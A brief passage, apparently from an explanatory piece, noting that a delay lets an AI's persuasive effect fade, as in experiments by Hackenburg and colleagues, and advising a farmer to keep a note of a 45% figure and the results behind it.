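A delay also gives an AI's persuasive effect time to fade, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But good reasons can fade from memory too, so the farmer should keep a note of the 45% and the results behind it.
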